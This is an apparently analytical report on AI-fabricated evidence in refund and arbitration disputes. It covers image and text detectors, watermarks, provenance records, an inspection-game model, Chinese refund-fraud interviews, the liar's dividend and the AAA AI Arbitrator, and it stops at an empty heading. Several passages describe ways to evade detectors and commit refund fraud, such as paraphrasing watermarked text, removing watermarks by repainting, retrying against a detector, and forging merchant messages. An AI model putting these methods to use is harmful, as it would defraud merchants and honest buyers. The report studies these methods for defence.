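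Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the conclusion is too pessimistic when a detector can see many items from the same source. Suppose that 55 per cent of generated photographs have some feature and 45 per cent of real ones do. A detector that looks for this feature in one photograph from each source will rank the pair correctly 55 per cent of the time. If it counts the feature in 100 independent photographs from each source, it will rank the sources correctly about 92 per cent of the time. In general, the number of items needed grows in proportion to (1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)), where δ is the TV for a single item and ε is the AUROC required. Halving the TV therefore quadruples the number needed, but a large enough number will suffice unless the TV is exactly zero.

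The vase dispute depends on one photograph, so the original bound applies. Chakraborty and colleagues consider cases such as a social-media account with a long history of posts. A sales platform that holds 100 refund photographs from one account is in a similar position if they all come from the same source. The theorem does not cover an account that mixes 95 genuine photographs with 5 fakes. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also points out that the original result does not account for the additional evidence a longer text can supply. For a photograph, however, the distance between whole images already includes everything in the pixels.

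The platform can ask the buyer for more evidence, such as a second angle or a short video. These views show the same scene, so they would not be independent samples, but a forger would have to keep every shard consistent across them. Compression can make forgeries harder to detect, because compressing every upload in the same way can lower TV or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it.

Both theorems describe averages over many items, so a generator that is nearly undetectable on average could still print an impossible postcode on this parcel.

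### Text detectors after three years

AI-written text was an early test of whether a detector can gain from the kind of contest Goodfellow and colleagues described. In 2023, OpenAI's detector caught 26 per cent of AI-written text in a set of difficult cases and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. OpenAI had taken it offline by July. Detectors of that period also failed when a second model paraphrased the text.

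In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained a paraphraser and a detector against each other. A language model wrote continuations of 160,000 human documents, and the paraphraser rewrote them. Its reward for each rewrite was the detector's estimate of the probability that a human had written it. The detector trained on the human text, the original AI text and the rewrites. Training alternated between the two until the detector stopped improving on a separate set of documents. When the text was paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not been used in training, RADAR's AUROC was 31.64 per cent higher than the best existing detector's.

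The procedure that hardens the detector also produces a paraphraser trained to evade it. Anyone who keeps training the paraphraser after the detector's training stops can adapt it further without the detector adapting in response.

RADAR has since fallen behind. In *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, it catches 66.8 per cent of directly generated text when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human text. Fast-DetectGPT catches 91.2 per cent and Binoculars 93.5 per cent, although both are "zero-shot" detectors, which need no training on labelled examples. RADAR does better on longer text, as Chakraborty and colleagues would predict. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), its AUROC is about 0.86 for single sentences and 0.96 for paragraphs.

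The best current detectors do better still. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram, a commercial system, as the most accurate of seven, with 0.982, ahead of GPTZero with 0.909. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading general-purpose models now match trained detectors, and one costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. AI writing can therefore still be distinguished from human writing, perhaps because few developers have tried to remove the differences.

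A judge usually needs to know more than these scores measure. The benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text* count a human text as AI prose even when a model has changed only about 2 per cent of the words, whereas Pangram applies the label only above a threshold of editing. A truthful complaint that a buyer asked an assistant to tidy up may therefore count as AI text under one definition but not the other. Since both parties in the vase dispute use AI to write their submissions, detection matters mainly for text presented as a record, such as a chat in which the seller agrees to pay.

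### People and models looking at damaged goods

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested detection on the kind of picture the vase dispute depends on. The researchers collected 200 genuine photographs in ten categories, including product defects, car damage, spoiled food, deliveries and receipts, and left out anything that looked professionally staged. GPT-4o described each photograph and wrote a prompt for recreating it, and six image generators each made one picture from every prompt. The resulting dataset, SLED-1400, contains the 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic pictures.

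The human judges were 136 adults without forensic training. Each saw ten genuine and ten synthetic pictures, could not zoom in, and answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". Four AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 1,400 pictures. Tan and colleagues also tried three specialised image detectors. The table shows how often each group called a picture synthetic, excluding "unsure" answers.

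| Source of the picture | People | AI models, average | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| All six generators | 65.4% | 44.1% | 9.2% |
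| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | 0% | At most 2.5% |

People were right 64.8 per cent of the time and mistook genuine photographs for synthetic ones about as often as the reverse. The models never called a genuine photograph synthetic, but on average they missed more than half of the fakes. Their raw accuracy, between 41.9 and 63.8 per cent, was lower than people's only because six sevenths of the pictures they saw were synthetic. If genuine and synthetic pictures count equally, the models average 72.0 per cent and people 64.8.

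In Tan and colleagues' study, people flagged as fake 48.5 per cent of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the two hardest generators to detect, and 35.8 per cent of genuine photographs. The gap of about 13 points is probably too large to be luck, so people can probably still tell the two apart slightly, though far too unreliably to decide a case. Tan and colleagues describe the results on the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance because a coin toss would also catch about half the fakes, but people who could not tell the difference would flag fakes and genuine photographs at the same rate.

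The errors depended on what the picture showed. People rejected 51.3 per cent of genuine receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. They were too trusting of pictures of damaged electronics, and missed 43.1 per cent of the fakes. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0 per cent of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6 per cent, presumably because people spent longest on the hardest pictures.

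People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30 per cent at the second-lowest of seven levels to 82 per cent at the highest, but GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65 per cent at level 5 to 29 per cent at level 7. A model that confidently calls nearly every photograph real will show this pattern on a set made up mostly of fakes, so the figures exaggerate the problem for a platform where most photographs are genuine.

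The models could distinguish fakes from genuine photographs better than their verdicts suggest. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its confidence to give a single suspicion score. Gemini 3 Flash scored a fake above a genuine photograph 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people. Lowering the threshold for calling a picture synthetic would therefore catch more fakes, but the models would start to reject genuine photographs.

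Adding more models helps little. If the four models had made independent errors, all four would have missed about 10 per cent of the fakes, but they all missed the same 38.8 per cent. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors. For example, all four models confidently called a synthetic picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes real, while a participant objected that nobody would serve burnt food that way. On 18.8 per cent of the pictures, most human judges were right and most models were wrong, and the reverse was true of 10.4 per cent. Most judges in both groups were wrong on another 15.2 per cent, so a vote between the groups could not correct those errors.

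Specialised detectors can fail badly when they fall behind the generators. UnivFD, from 2023, caught none of the 1,200 fakes, and CNNDetect, from 2020, caught 1.2 per cent. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot for now* introduced CNNDetect, which looks for traces left by an earlier type of generator. Three old detectors do not represent the whole field, and a detector trained on these six generators might do much better until the next generators appeared.

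SLED-1400 is still a laboratory test. Tan and colleagues warned participants that some pictures were synthetic, a warning that employees who process refunds don't get. They also showed the pictures almost exactly as generated, whereas messaging apps often shrink and compress the fakes that circulate. On the other hand, participants had no case file or second photograph and could not ask for the broken pieces.

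### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags. The table shows how a hypothetical detector would perform on 10,000 photographs if it caught 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine ones.

| | 2% are fake | 20% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 180 | 1,800 |
| Genuine photographs flagged | 490 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 82% |
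| Fakes missed | 20 | 200 |
| Share of unflagged photographs that are fake | 0.2% | 2.6% |

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by 90/5, or 18, whatever the odds were before. When 2 per cent of photographs are fake, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a flag raises them to 18 to 49 and the photograph is still more likely to be genuine. A platform that refused every flagged claim would turn away nearly three honest buyers for every dishonest one.

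At the rates in SLED-1400, an untrained person's suspicion multiplies the odds of fakery by only 1.8, which would raise a 2 per cent chance to 3.6 per cent and a 20 per cent chance to 31 per cent.

A flag from one of the AI models should be much stronger evidence of fakery, since none of them flagged a genuine photograph. But the test included only 200 genuine photographs, and a model that wrongly flags as many as about 1.5 per cent of them could plausibly have flagged none in a sample that small. At that error rate, and with 2 per cent of photographs fake, about 37 per cent of flags would be right. If the error rate is close to zero, nearly all flags would be right. Telling these cases apart would require a much larger set of genuine photographs. When the forger has a good generator, the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a photograph is genuine. If every fake came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image,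 a pass from a model would lower the chance of fakery only from 2 to 1.9 per cent.

If the platform tests only photographs that a seller has disputed for a specific reason, the share of fakes among them will probably be higher, which would make each flag more reliable. A second flag from an equally accurate detector also raises the chance that a photograph is fake from 27 to 87 per cent, if the two detectors make independent errors.

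A forger can adapt to a detector without training anything. Suppose the forger can run the platform's detector, makes ten versions of a picture, and submits one that passes. If the detector catches each version independently 90 per cent of the time, at least one of the ten will pass in 65 per cent of attempts, so the detector catches only 35 per cent of forgers. When 2 per cent of photographs are fake, only about 12 per cent of the photographs it flags are then actually fake. Versions of the same scene probably tend to pass or fail together, so the real drop in detection may be smaller. A platform can limit the drop by keeping its detector private and restricting how often anyone can query it.

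### Provenance records and watermarks

A judge can check a file's provenance record instead of looking for traces of fabrication. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes the best-known standard for these records, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program lists the file's origin and edits, adds a *hash* (a short code computed from the file's contents), and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file has not changed since the holder of that key signed it.

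A signed photograph can still mislead if it comes with a false description. A forger could also photograph a generated picture displayed on a high-quality screen, and the camera would sign the result. Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything, and software that relies on an old list of trusted keys may still accept a key that has been withdrawn.

Provenance records are also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot of an image, or uploading it to a platform that re-encodes it, breaks the link between the record and the file. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery as long as most authentic photographs lack one too.

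A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into the content itself. In one method for text, the model's software uses each word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list for the next word, and the model favours green words. Someone writing without the lists would choose about 100 green words in 200, give or take 7, so a 200-word text with 150 green words almost certainly carries the watermark. Image watermarks hide a pattern in the random noise from which many generators start, or in fine detail in the finished picture. Google's SynthID is a prominent example of watermarking.

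A watermark is good evidence that a particular generator produced the content, but its absence shows little, because many generators do not add one and anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer. Tan and colleagues also point out that a forger can make a picture with a strong generator and then have a local model repaint it slightly, which removes the watermark without visibly changing the picture.

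Watermarked text had the same weakness early on. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues had a model paraphrase watermarked passages several times, and the share that a detector caught fell from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent, with 1 per cent of human passages wrongly flagged. This is consistent with their bound, because a watermark raises TV by deliberately making AI text different from human text, and paraphrasing lowers it again.

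They also showed that watermarks can incriminate innocent people. They queried a watermarked model a million times to estimate the green lists for 181 common words, and could then help a person write text that the detector attributed to the model. A dishonest seller could more simply run the buyer's genuine photograph through a watermarking image editor and present the marked copy as the one it had received by email.

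| | Supports the claim that | Main ways to defeat it | If nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's provenance record | A known device made this file, unchanged since signing | Photographing a screen, stealing a key | The file may be genuine but have lost its record |
| Generator's watermark | A known generator made or altered this content | Repainting, using a generator without one, copying the mark | The content may be genuine or come from another generator |

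An honest buyer can use a provenance record to support a photograph, and a seller can use a watermark to challenge one. Neither method helps with an ordinary photograph that has no record or watermark, so the judge has to rely on looking at the picture.

### Does any single method suffice?

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva claim that no single method is enough for legal purposes once people have altered the files, and that courts need to combine several. Their benchmark starts with 12,000 AI-generated items, split equally among images, audio and video. Applying six kinds of alteration, from simple compression to deliberate watermark removal, produces 72,000 samples. The table shows the reported share of items that each method identified, with a threshold meant to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of natural media.

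| Method | Unaltered | Compressed, cropped or re-encoded | Redrawn by another model | Watermark removal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Signature watermark | 97.8% | 64.3% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| Tree Ring watermark | 97.3% | 71.8% | 52.3% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian Shading watermark | 99.3% | 86.2% | 67.1% | 24.3% |
| All combined | 99.9% | 92.1% | 78.4% | 41.3% |

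The general pattern is plausible, since a hash fails after any change to the file while a watermark weakens gradually. But the exact figures deserve little trust because there are serious problems with how the benchmark was built. All three watermarks are designed for image generators, yet the published results also cover audio and video. Some of the video came from closed systems such as Sora, and the paper does not explain how the watermarks were added to it. The sample sizes are also inconsistent, since the test set has 2,400 items, or 800 for each medium, but the results table lists 2,000 for each.

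The paper reports that its combined system meets the threshold for domestic courts after compression and after redrawing, but under its own formula no item could meet it. The paper combines three checks into a score *L* = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*s*₁)(1 − *w*₂*s*₂)(1 − *w*₃*s*₃), where each *s* is the result of one check, between 0 and 1, and each *w* is its weight. The third check is a cryptographic proof that an approved model produced the item. The paper then treats *L*/(1 − *L*) as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds, and requires a ratio of at least 10 for a domestic court. The weights for courts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Even if all three checks score 1, *L* is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.748, and the ratio is just under 3.

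By the ordinary definition of a likelihood ratio, however, one watermark is enough. Gaussian Shading identified 86.2 per cent of compressed items and was set to flag 0.1 per cent of natural ones, which gives a ratio of 862. After a removal attack, fewer watermarks survive and the ratio falls to 243, but a surviving watermark is still strong evidence by itself.

The score also adds up findings that can conflict. It treats a detected watermark as support for an item's authenticity, in the sense that the item's origin is known. But if the buyer offers a picture as a photograph of a real vase, a generator's watermark in it is evidence against the buyer, while a camera's signature is evidence for the buyer. Adding the two would hide the conflict that the judge most needs to see.

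The claim that no single method suffices may still be right, because the benchmark's 12,000 items are all synthetic. It measures how often each method recognises AI output, but provides almost no evidence of how often an honest party could prove that a photograph is real. Testing that would require genuine photographs from ordinary phones, with and without provenance records, sent through the same apps and platforms as the fakes.

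## How does cheap fabrication change what parties do and what evidence is worth?

Fabrication can make a genuine photograph weaker evidence even if nobody examines it. A photograph helps a judge only if people making true claims produce photographs more often than people making false ones. Image generators reduce that difference, so honest claimants' photographs become weaker evidence too.

### What a photograph is worth

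Suppose a platform initially considers a damage claim equally likely to be true or false. If 90 per cent of true claims and 2 per cent of false ones come with a convincing photograph, a photograph multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/2, or 45. This likelihood ratio raises the probability from 50 to 98 per cent. The table shows what happens as more false claimants produce a convincing photograph, while honest claimants still supply one 90 per cent of the time.

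| False claims with a photograph | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is true, with a photograph | Chance the claim is true, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 98% | 9% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The lack of a photograph remains strong evidence against a claim long after having one has stopped being strong evidence for it. A platform may therefore have good reason to keep requiring photographs that it no longer trusts much, which disadvantages honest buyers who did not take any.

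Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make a related argument about science in *Phantom Evidence*. They compare how often a result looks convincing when the claim behind it is true and when it is false. Results usually look convincing already when the claim is true, so the value of the evidence depends mostly on how often they look convincing when the claim is false. Generative AI makes this happen more often because its developers train it to produce output that people find plausible.

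Their main example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. Suppose that a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95 per cent of the time and a spurious one 90 per cent of the time. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. A harder test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick the right picture from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, passing has a likelihood ratio of 90. The same reconstruction can be put to both tests, but a generator without information from the brain could pass the second only by chance.

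Making an image sharper adds no evidence, because the extra detail comes from the generator and not from the event. Extra pictures may also add little if their errors are correlated. In a simplified model that Kamitani and Shirakawa use, *n* pictures whose errors have correlation ρ are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten pictures with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

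Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. By their formula, if a generator produces a convincing fake only 2 per cent of the time, 18 independent attempts will produce at least one about 30 per cent of the time. Retries could therefore account for the fall from 98 to 75 per cent in the table without any improvement in the generator.

A detector does not solve this problem because, as Kamitani and Shirakawa write, "Detection is a matter of provenance, not of truth." If a buyer uses AI to brighten a dark photograph of real shards, the detector may flag the photograph even though the claim is true. A false claim can also come with an authentic photograph.

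They recommend measuring how often false claims produce convincing results. A platform could have its staff submit fabricated claims and count how many are approved. They also recommend checks that are easiest to pass when the claim is true. For example, a platform could ask a buyer who reports a broken vase to return the pieces. A buyer with an intact vase would have to break it first, though an honest buyer would still have to post the pieces.

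### How often a judge should check

When fakes become cheaper, judges can check more often, and claimants can adjust to the checks. Suppose a successful false claim is worth *v* to the claimant, fabricating the evidence costs *k*, and a claimant who is caught loses *F*. Inspecting a claim costs the judge *c* and detects a fake with probability *d*, and the judge loses *L* by accepting a fake.

If the judge inspects a share *p* of claims, a fabricated claim earns (1 − *pd*)*v* − *pdF* − *k* on average. Setting this to zero gives the inspection rate at which a dishonest claimant neither gains nor loses by fabricating:

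*p* = (*v* − *k*)/(*d*(*v* + *F*)).

Let *s* be the share of claims that are fake. An inspection saves the judge *sdL* on average and costs *c*, so inspecting just pays for itself when

*s* = *c*/(*dL*).

The equilibrium of this *inspection game* is where both equations hold. If nobody fabricated, the judge would stop inspecting, and parties would again gain by fabricating. If fakes became more common than *c*/(*dL*), the judge would inspect everything, and parties would no longer gain by fabricating if inspection is good enough.

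The table uses *v* = £1,000, *F* = £4,000, *c* = £30 and *L* = £1,000.

| Cost of fabrication | Chance that inspection detects a fake | Claims inspected | Claims that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 60% | 17% | 5% |
| Nothing | 60% | 33% | 5% |
| Nothing | 30% | 67% | 10% |
| Nothing | 20% | 100% | 15% |

When fabrication becomes free, the judge has to inspect twice as many claims, but the share of fakes stays the same because it depends only on the judge's costs and skill. More convincing fakes lower *d*, which raises both the inspection rate and the share of fakes.

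If fakes cost nothing to make and inspection detects less than 20 per cent of them, even inspecting every claim won't deter dishonest claimants. At a detection rate of 15 per cent, a fake claim still earns £250 on average when the judge inspects everything, so every dishonest claimant submits one. The judge would then inspect only if more than 20 per cent of claims were fake, and would otherwise do better to accept them all.

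The number of fakes a judge catches is a poor guide to how many there are. In both of the first two rows, 500 of 10,000 claims are fake, but the judge catches 50 in the first and 100 in the second. A platform could truthfully announce that it had caught twice as many fakes even though the rate of fraud had not changed.

The judge would do much better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. In the first two rows, inspections and accepted fakes together cost £50 per claim. If the judge could credibly promise to inspect slightly more than a third of claims, nobody would fabricate evidence even if doing so were free, and the cost would fall to about £10 per claim. The promise is hard to keep because, once the fakes stop, each inspection looks like a waste of £30.

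### The cost to honest claimants

This model's most serious omission is the possibility that the judge wrongly accuses an honest claimant. Suppose a judge who inspects genuine evidence mistakes it for fake 5 per cent of the time. Of the 9,500 honest claimants in the example, the judge accuses 79 when fabrication costs £500 and 158 when it is free. In both cases, most of the people accused are honest.

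Heavier penalties do not help honest claimants. If a wrongly accused claimant loses the claim and also pays the penalty *F*, an honest claimant's average loss is *f*(*v* − *k*)/*d*, where *f* is the rate of false alarms. That is £42 when fabrication costs £500 and £83 when it is free. The loss does not depend on *F* because a larger penalty allows the judge to inspect less often but makes each wrongful accusation more harmful, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

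A judge who cares about wrongful refusals will tolerate more fraud before inspecting. If the judge counts each one as a £1,000 loss, the same as accepting a fake, inspecting is worth the cost only when at least about 12 per cent of claims are fake, instead of 5 per cent.

The model also leaves out differences in what claimants stand to gain and how readily they cheat. If fewer than 5 per cent are willing to cheat, all of those willing can do so without making inspection worthwhile. The model also omits that platforms can keep records of a claimant's history, and that the other party may challenge a photograph, which gives the judge a reason to inspect that claim instead of a random one.

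Small claims may also not be worth inspecting. If the vase is worth £30 and inspection detects 60 per cent of fakes, a £30 inspection saves an average of at most £18, even if every claim is false.

### Refund fraud in Chinese e-commerce

Chinese shopping platforms often approve small claims for this reason, and many let the buyer keep the goods. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 29 people, of whom 17 had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms (one had done both). The merchants sold goods such as food, clothing and cosmetics, mostly on Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin. One platform worker said claims of up to 20 yuan (about £2) were mostly approved directly and written off as an internal loss.

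A merchant described fabrication as a free bet for the buyer, who keeps the goods even if the claim fails. In the inspection game, this makes both *k* and *F* zero, so fabrication is profitable at any inspection rate unless detection is certain.

Zhang and colleagues sort the tactics that interviewees described into four phases of a sale.

| Phase | What dishonest buyers did | How AI helped |
|---|---|---|
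| Purchase | Used many accounts to exploit coupons and shipping subsidies | Creating customer profiles and histories that look human |
| Dispute | Claimed for mould, cracks or breakage without returning anything | Making pictures of defects |
| Return | Obtained an early refund, then returned a counterfeit | Persuading automated systems to pay before the merchant saw the goods |
| Negotiation | Threatened bad reviews or complaints to regulators | Making false pictures to publish |

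AI seems to matter least in the last phase, which is mostly ordinary extortion. In the dispute phase, the forgeries included more than pictures of the goods. One platform worker had seen forged messages in which a merchant appeared to agree to a refund. One merchant knew of a single altered photograph that had supported claims against four shops.

Merchants relied first on their knowledge of their products. One clothing seller rejected a claim about a detached zip because it was sewn in too deeply to fall off a new garment. Others consulted colleagues, posted suspicious pictures in merchants' group chats, or checked the file's metadata. Platforms sorted claims by price and the buyer's record, and could send unusual ones to staff.

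Many merchants also asked for a video or more photographs. One platform worker said people with fabricated pictures usually could not supply them, but a merchant said most customers declined to film themselves opening a parcel. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. If, for example, 95 per cent of dishonest buyers and 70 per cent of honest ones refused, a refusal would multiply the odds of dishonesty by less than 1.4.

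Offering a replacement instead of money may work better, because merchants found that dishonest buyers wanted cash. An honest buyer with a broken vase may well accept a replacement, but a dishonest buyer could also accept one and sell it.

Dishonest buyers had ways around many of these defences. One merchant's detection tool mainly looked for watermarks, so it found nothing once someone had removed them. Fraudsters switched devices and internet connections so that platforms could not link their accounts. When a digital forgery was not enough, some damaged real goods, such as by ripping clothes or breaking mirrors. One buyer broke only part of a necklace for the photograph so that the rest remained usable. Zhang and colleagues also cite security research on tools that could defeat a request for live footage by feeding a prepared video into a phone's camera system.

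Cheating was also much easier for buyers than proving it was for merchants. Twelve of the 17 merchant-side interviewees said that gathering evidence was disproportionately burdensome compared with making a claim. A fruit seller earned about one yuan per order, so contesting a claim was rarely worth the labour. Another merchant kept surveillance footage of every shipment, because only very strong evidence would persuade the platform to reject a claim. Many merchants gave refunds because a bad review could cost them more.

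### AI evidence and AI screening

Interviewees described automated systems deciding disputes that involved AI-generated evidence. One merchant said "we can only use AI to identify AI" but found the results unconvincing. Platform workers reported that dispute chatbots could mistake an AI-generated picture for proof of a quality problem, and that some claims went through the automated process with only two pictures. When staff were involved, they checked the software's warnings before contacting the customer.

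The automated systems in these accounts mostly erred by paying false claims. A system that an insurer or shop designed to limit its payments could instead refuse true ones. Which mistake is more likely depends on who bears the cost. Chinese platforms, for example, kept customers happy by approving refunds, and merchants often bore the loss.

Zhang and colleagues suggest printing a unique code or random pattern inside each parcel to tie each photograph to a particular shipment. This would stop buyers from using one picture against four shops, but the buyer in the vase dispute could still photograph an intact vase beside the code and add the cracks with AI. They also propose that platforms share digital fingerprints of fraudulent images, but this helps only if someone reuses an image, and a generator can make a new one for every claim.

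Interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Zhang and colleagues chose people who had been involved in refund fraud cases, so most of them had probably seen it. They did not interview any fraudsters. The merchants could not count the fakes that had fooled them, and some of the pictures they suspected may have been genuine, since many had no way to check. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, 57 per cent of merchants had seen refund and policy abuse increase over the past year, but that category includes much more than AI-made evidence.

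### The liar's dividend

When evidence is easy to fabricate, people who fabricate nothing can also benefit, by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) introduced the term *liar's dividend* for this advantage. It describes two ways to deny a true accusation. One is to fabricate evidence that contradicts it, which is risky because someone may expose the forgery. The other is to claim that the genuine evidence is forged, which requires no technology. Chesney and Citron argue that this second denial becomes more believable as the public learns more about fakes.

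*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the dividend as the probability that the audience gives to a genuine recording being fake. If a shop really left a voicemail promising a refund, and the judge believes that 5 per cent of such recordings are fake, the shop's dividend is 5 per cent before the judge considers any other evidence.

Better fakes and public warnings can both increase the dividend, but they affect accuracy differently. Suppose 5 per cent of recordings are fake and the judge thinks only 1 per cent are. A warning that raises the judge's estimate to 5 per cent increases the dividend but also corrects a mistake. If alarming news stories then raise the estimate to 30 per cent, the extra 25 points are unjustified doubt, which helps the shop and hurts an honest buyer. If forgery becomes more common, greater doubt is justified, but it still hurts a buyer whose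 recording is real.

Provenance records shift suspicion onto people who lack them. Suppose that 5 per cent of recordings are fake, that 80 per cent of genuine ones carry a camera's signature, and that no fake does. A signed recording is then certainly genuine, but the chance that an unsigned one is fake rises from 5 to 21 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a penalty for not signing. A buyer whose old phone cannot sign recordings would face it without having chosen to leave them unsigned.

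In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether false denials work. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real, embarrassing statement by one of four politicians. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response or an invented one that called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

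Two of the experiments compared written reports with video. The table shows the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Response | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | Not significant | +0.14 |

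In the 2021 text experiment, about 44 per cent of participants opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32 to 34 per cent after a false denial. In the one experiment that included an apology, the response stressing uncertainty won more support than the apology.

These gains do not show that the denials created doubt, because Schiff and colleagues found that belief in the scandal did not consistently fall, even when support for the politician rose. Some supporters may instead have welcomed a reason to stay loyal. A judge in a refund dispute usually has no loyalty to the shop, so a denial could help the shop less. The participants also saw no opponent's reply to the denial and had no way to check the evidence.

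Video may no longer be as hard to deny as it was. Schiff and colleagues expected video to be harder to deny because people would think it harder to fake, but video generators have improved greatly since 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in the 2021 experiment to 8 per cent in the 2022 experiment, the only one in which a denial worked against video. But the 2022 experiment also took place just after an election and used a different pool of participants, so greater awareness may not explain the result.

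In the Chinese interviews, people described a similar tactic in commercial disputes. One merchant would tactfully suggest to a buyer that a picture might be fake, then offer some compensation once the buyer's resistance had weakened. A platform worker called raising the suspicion of AI "just a stalling tactic", because staff had no way to verify it. Both were talking about claims they distrusted, but the tactic could also wear down an honest buyer who cannot prove that a photograph is real.

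A false denial usually costs the shop nothing and carries no penalty, so the shop can deny every photograph. Each denial either casts doubt on the buyer's claim or makes the platform pay for an inspection. The platform could discourage false denials by fining the shop whenever an inspection shows that the photograph is genuine. But the fine would also discourage honest doubts, because the shop was not there when the buyer opened the box and often cannot know whether the picture is real.

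## How reliable is automated adjudication in courts, arbitration and online disputes?

Parties have more reason to fight over a claim in court or arbitration than over a £30 vase that a sales platform can write off. Some arbitrators now use AI to prepare their decisions, and some litigants have filed AI-made evidence. Measuring how often a procedure reaches the right result requires testing it on cases with known answers, or at least comparing its decisions with those of people who decide the same cases independently. Institutions more often describe their safeguards than report such tests, so the parties learn who is supposed to catch errors but not how many are missed.

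### How the AI Arbitrator works

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, opened its AI Arbitrator to construction cases on 3 November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), although National Law Review reported a September launch. The system now also takes two-party commercial cases that the arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. The claim must be for money, and binding arbitration is not available in California, according to the association's *Release Notes* of July 2026.

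Both parties must agree to use the system. If the respondent refuses but the contract requires arbitration by the American Arbitration Association, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The table lists the stages of a case, as set out in the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and on the product page.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Proposes a checklist for conflicts of interest | The claimant pays $2,500, and the respondent has ten business days to agree and answer |
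| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties file their evidence and arguments, then check the summaries |
| Case summary | Identifies the key issues and writes a narrative and timeline | The parties comment |
| Analysis | Analyses each key issue | A human arbitrator edits the issues and gives feedback on the analysis |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the award |

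The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the Association's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the Association removes that person and the AI picks another.

The parties can correct the summaries, but they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or the draft award. Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra work, and the owner points to a clause requiring written approval. If the summary leaves out an email from the owner approving the work, the builder can point this out. But the builder learns only from the signed award if the draft treated that email as too vague to count. The parties then have ten business days to ask for corrections, but the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

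The party checks are also weaker when one side files no submission. Once the respondent has agreed to the process, the case goes ahead even if they file nothing. Under the rules, the AI and the arbitrator may consider only what the submissions contain, so both then work from one side's account.

Under the Association's rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but on its product page the Association stresses that the tool does not decide cases on its own. Both descriptions fit a system in which a person must sign every award. Which one is closer to what happens in practice depends on how often arbitrators depart from the AI's draft, and the product page gives no figure for this.

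### What the Association has measured

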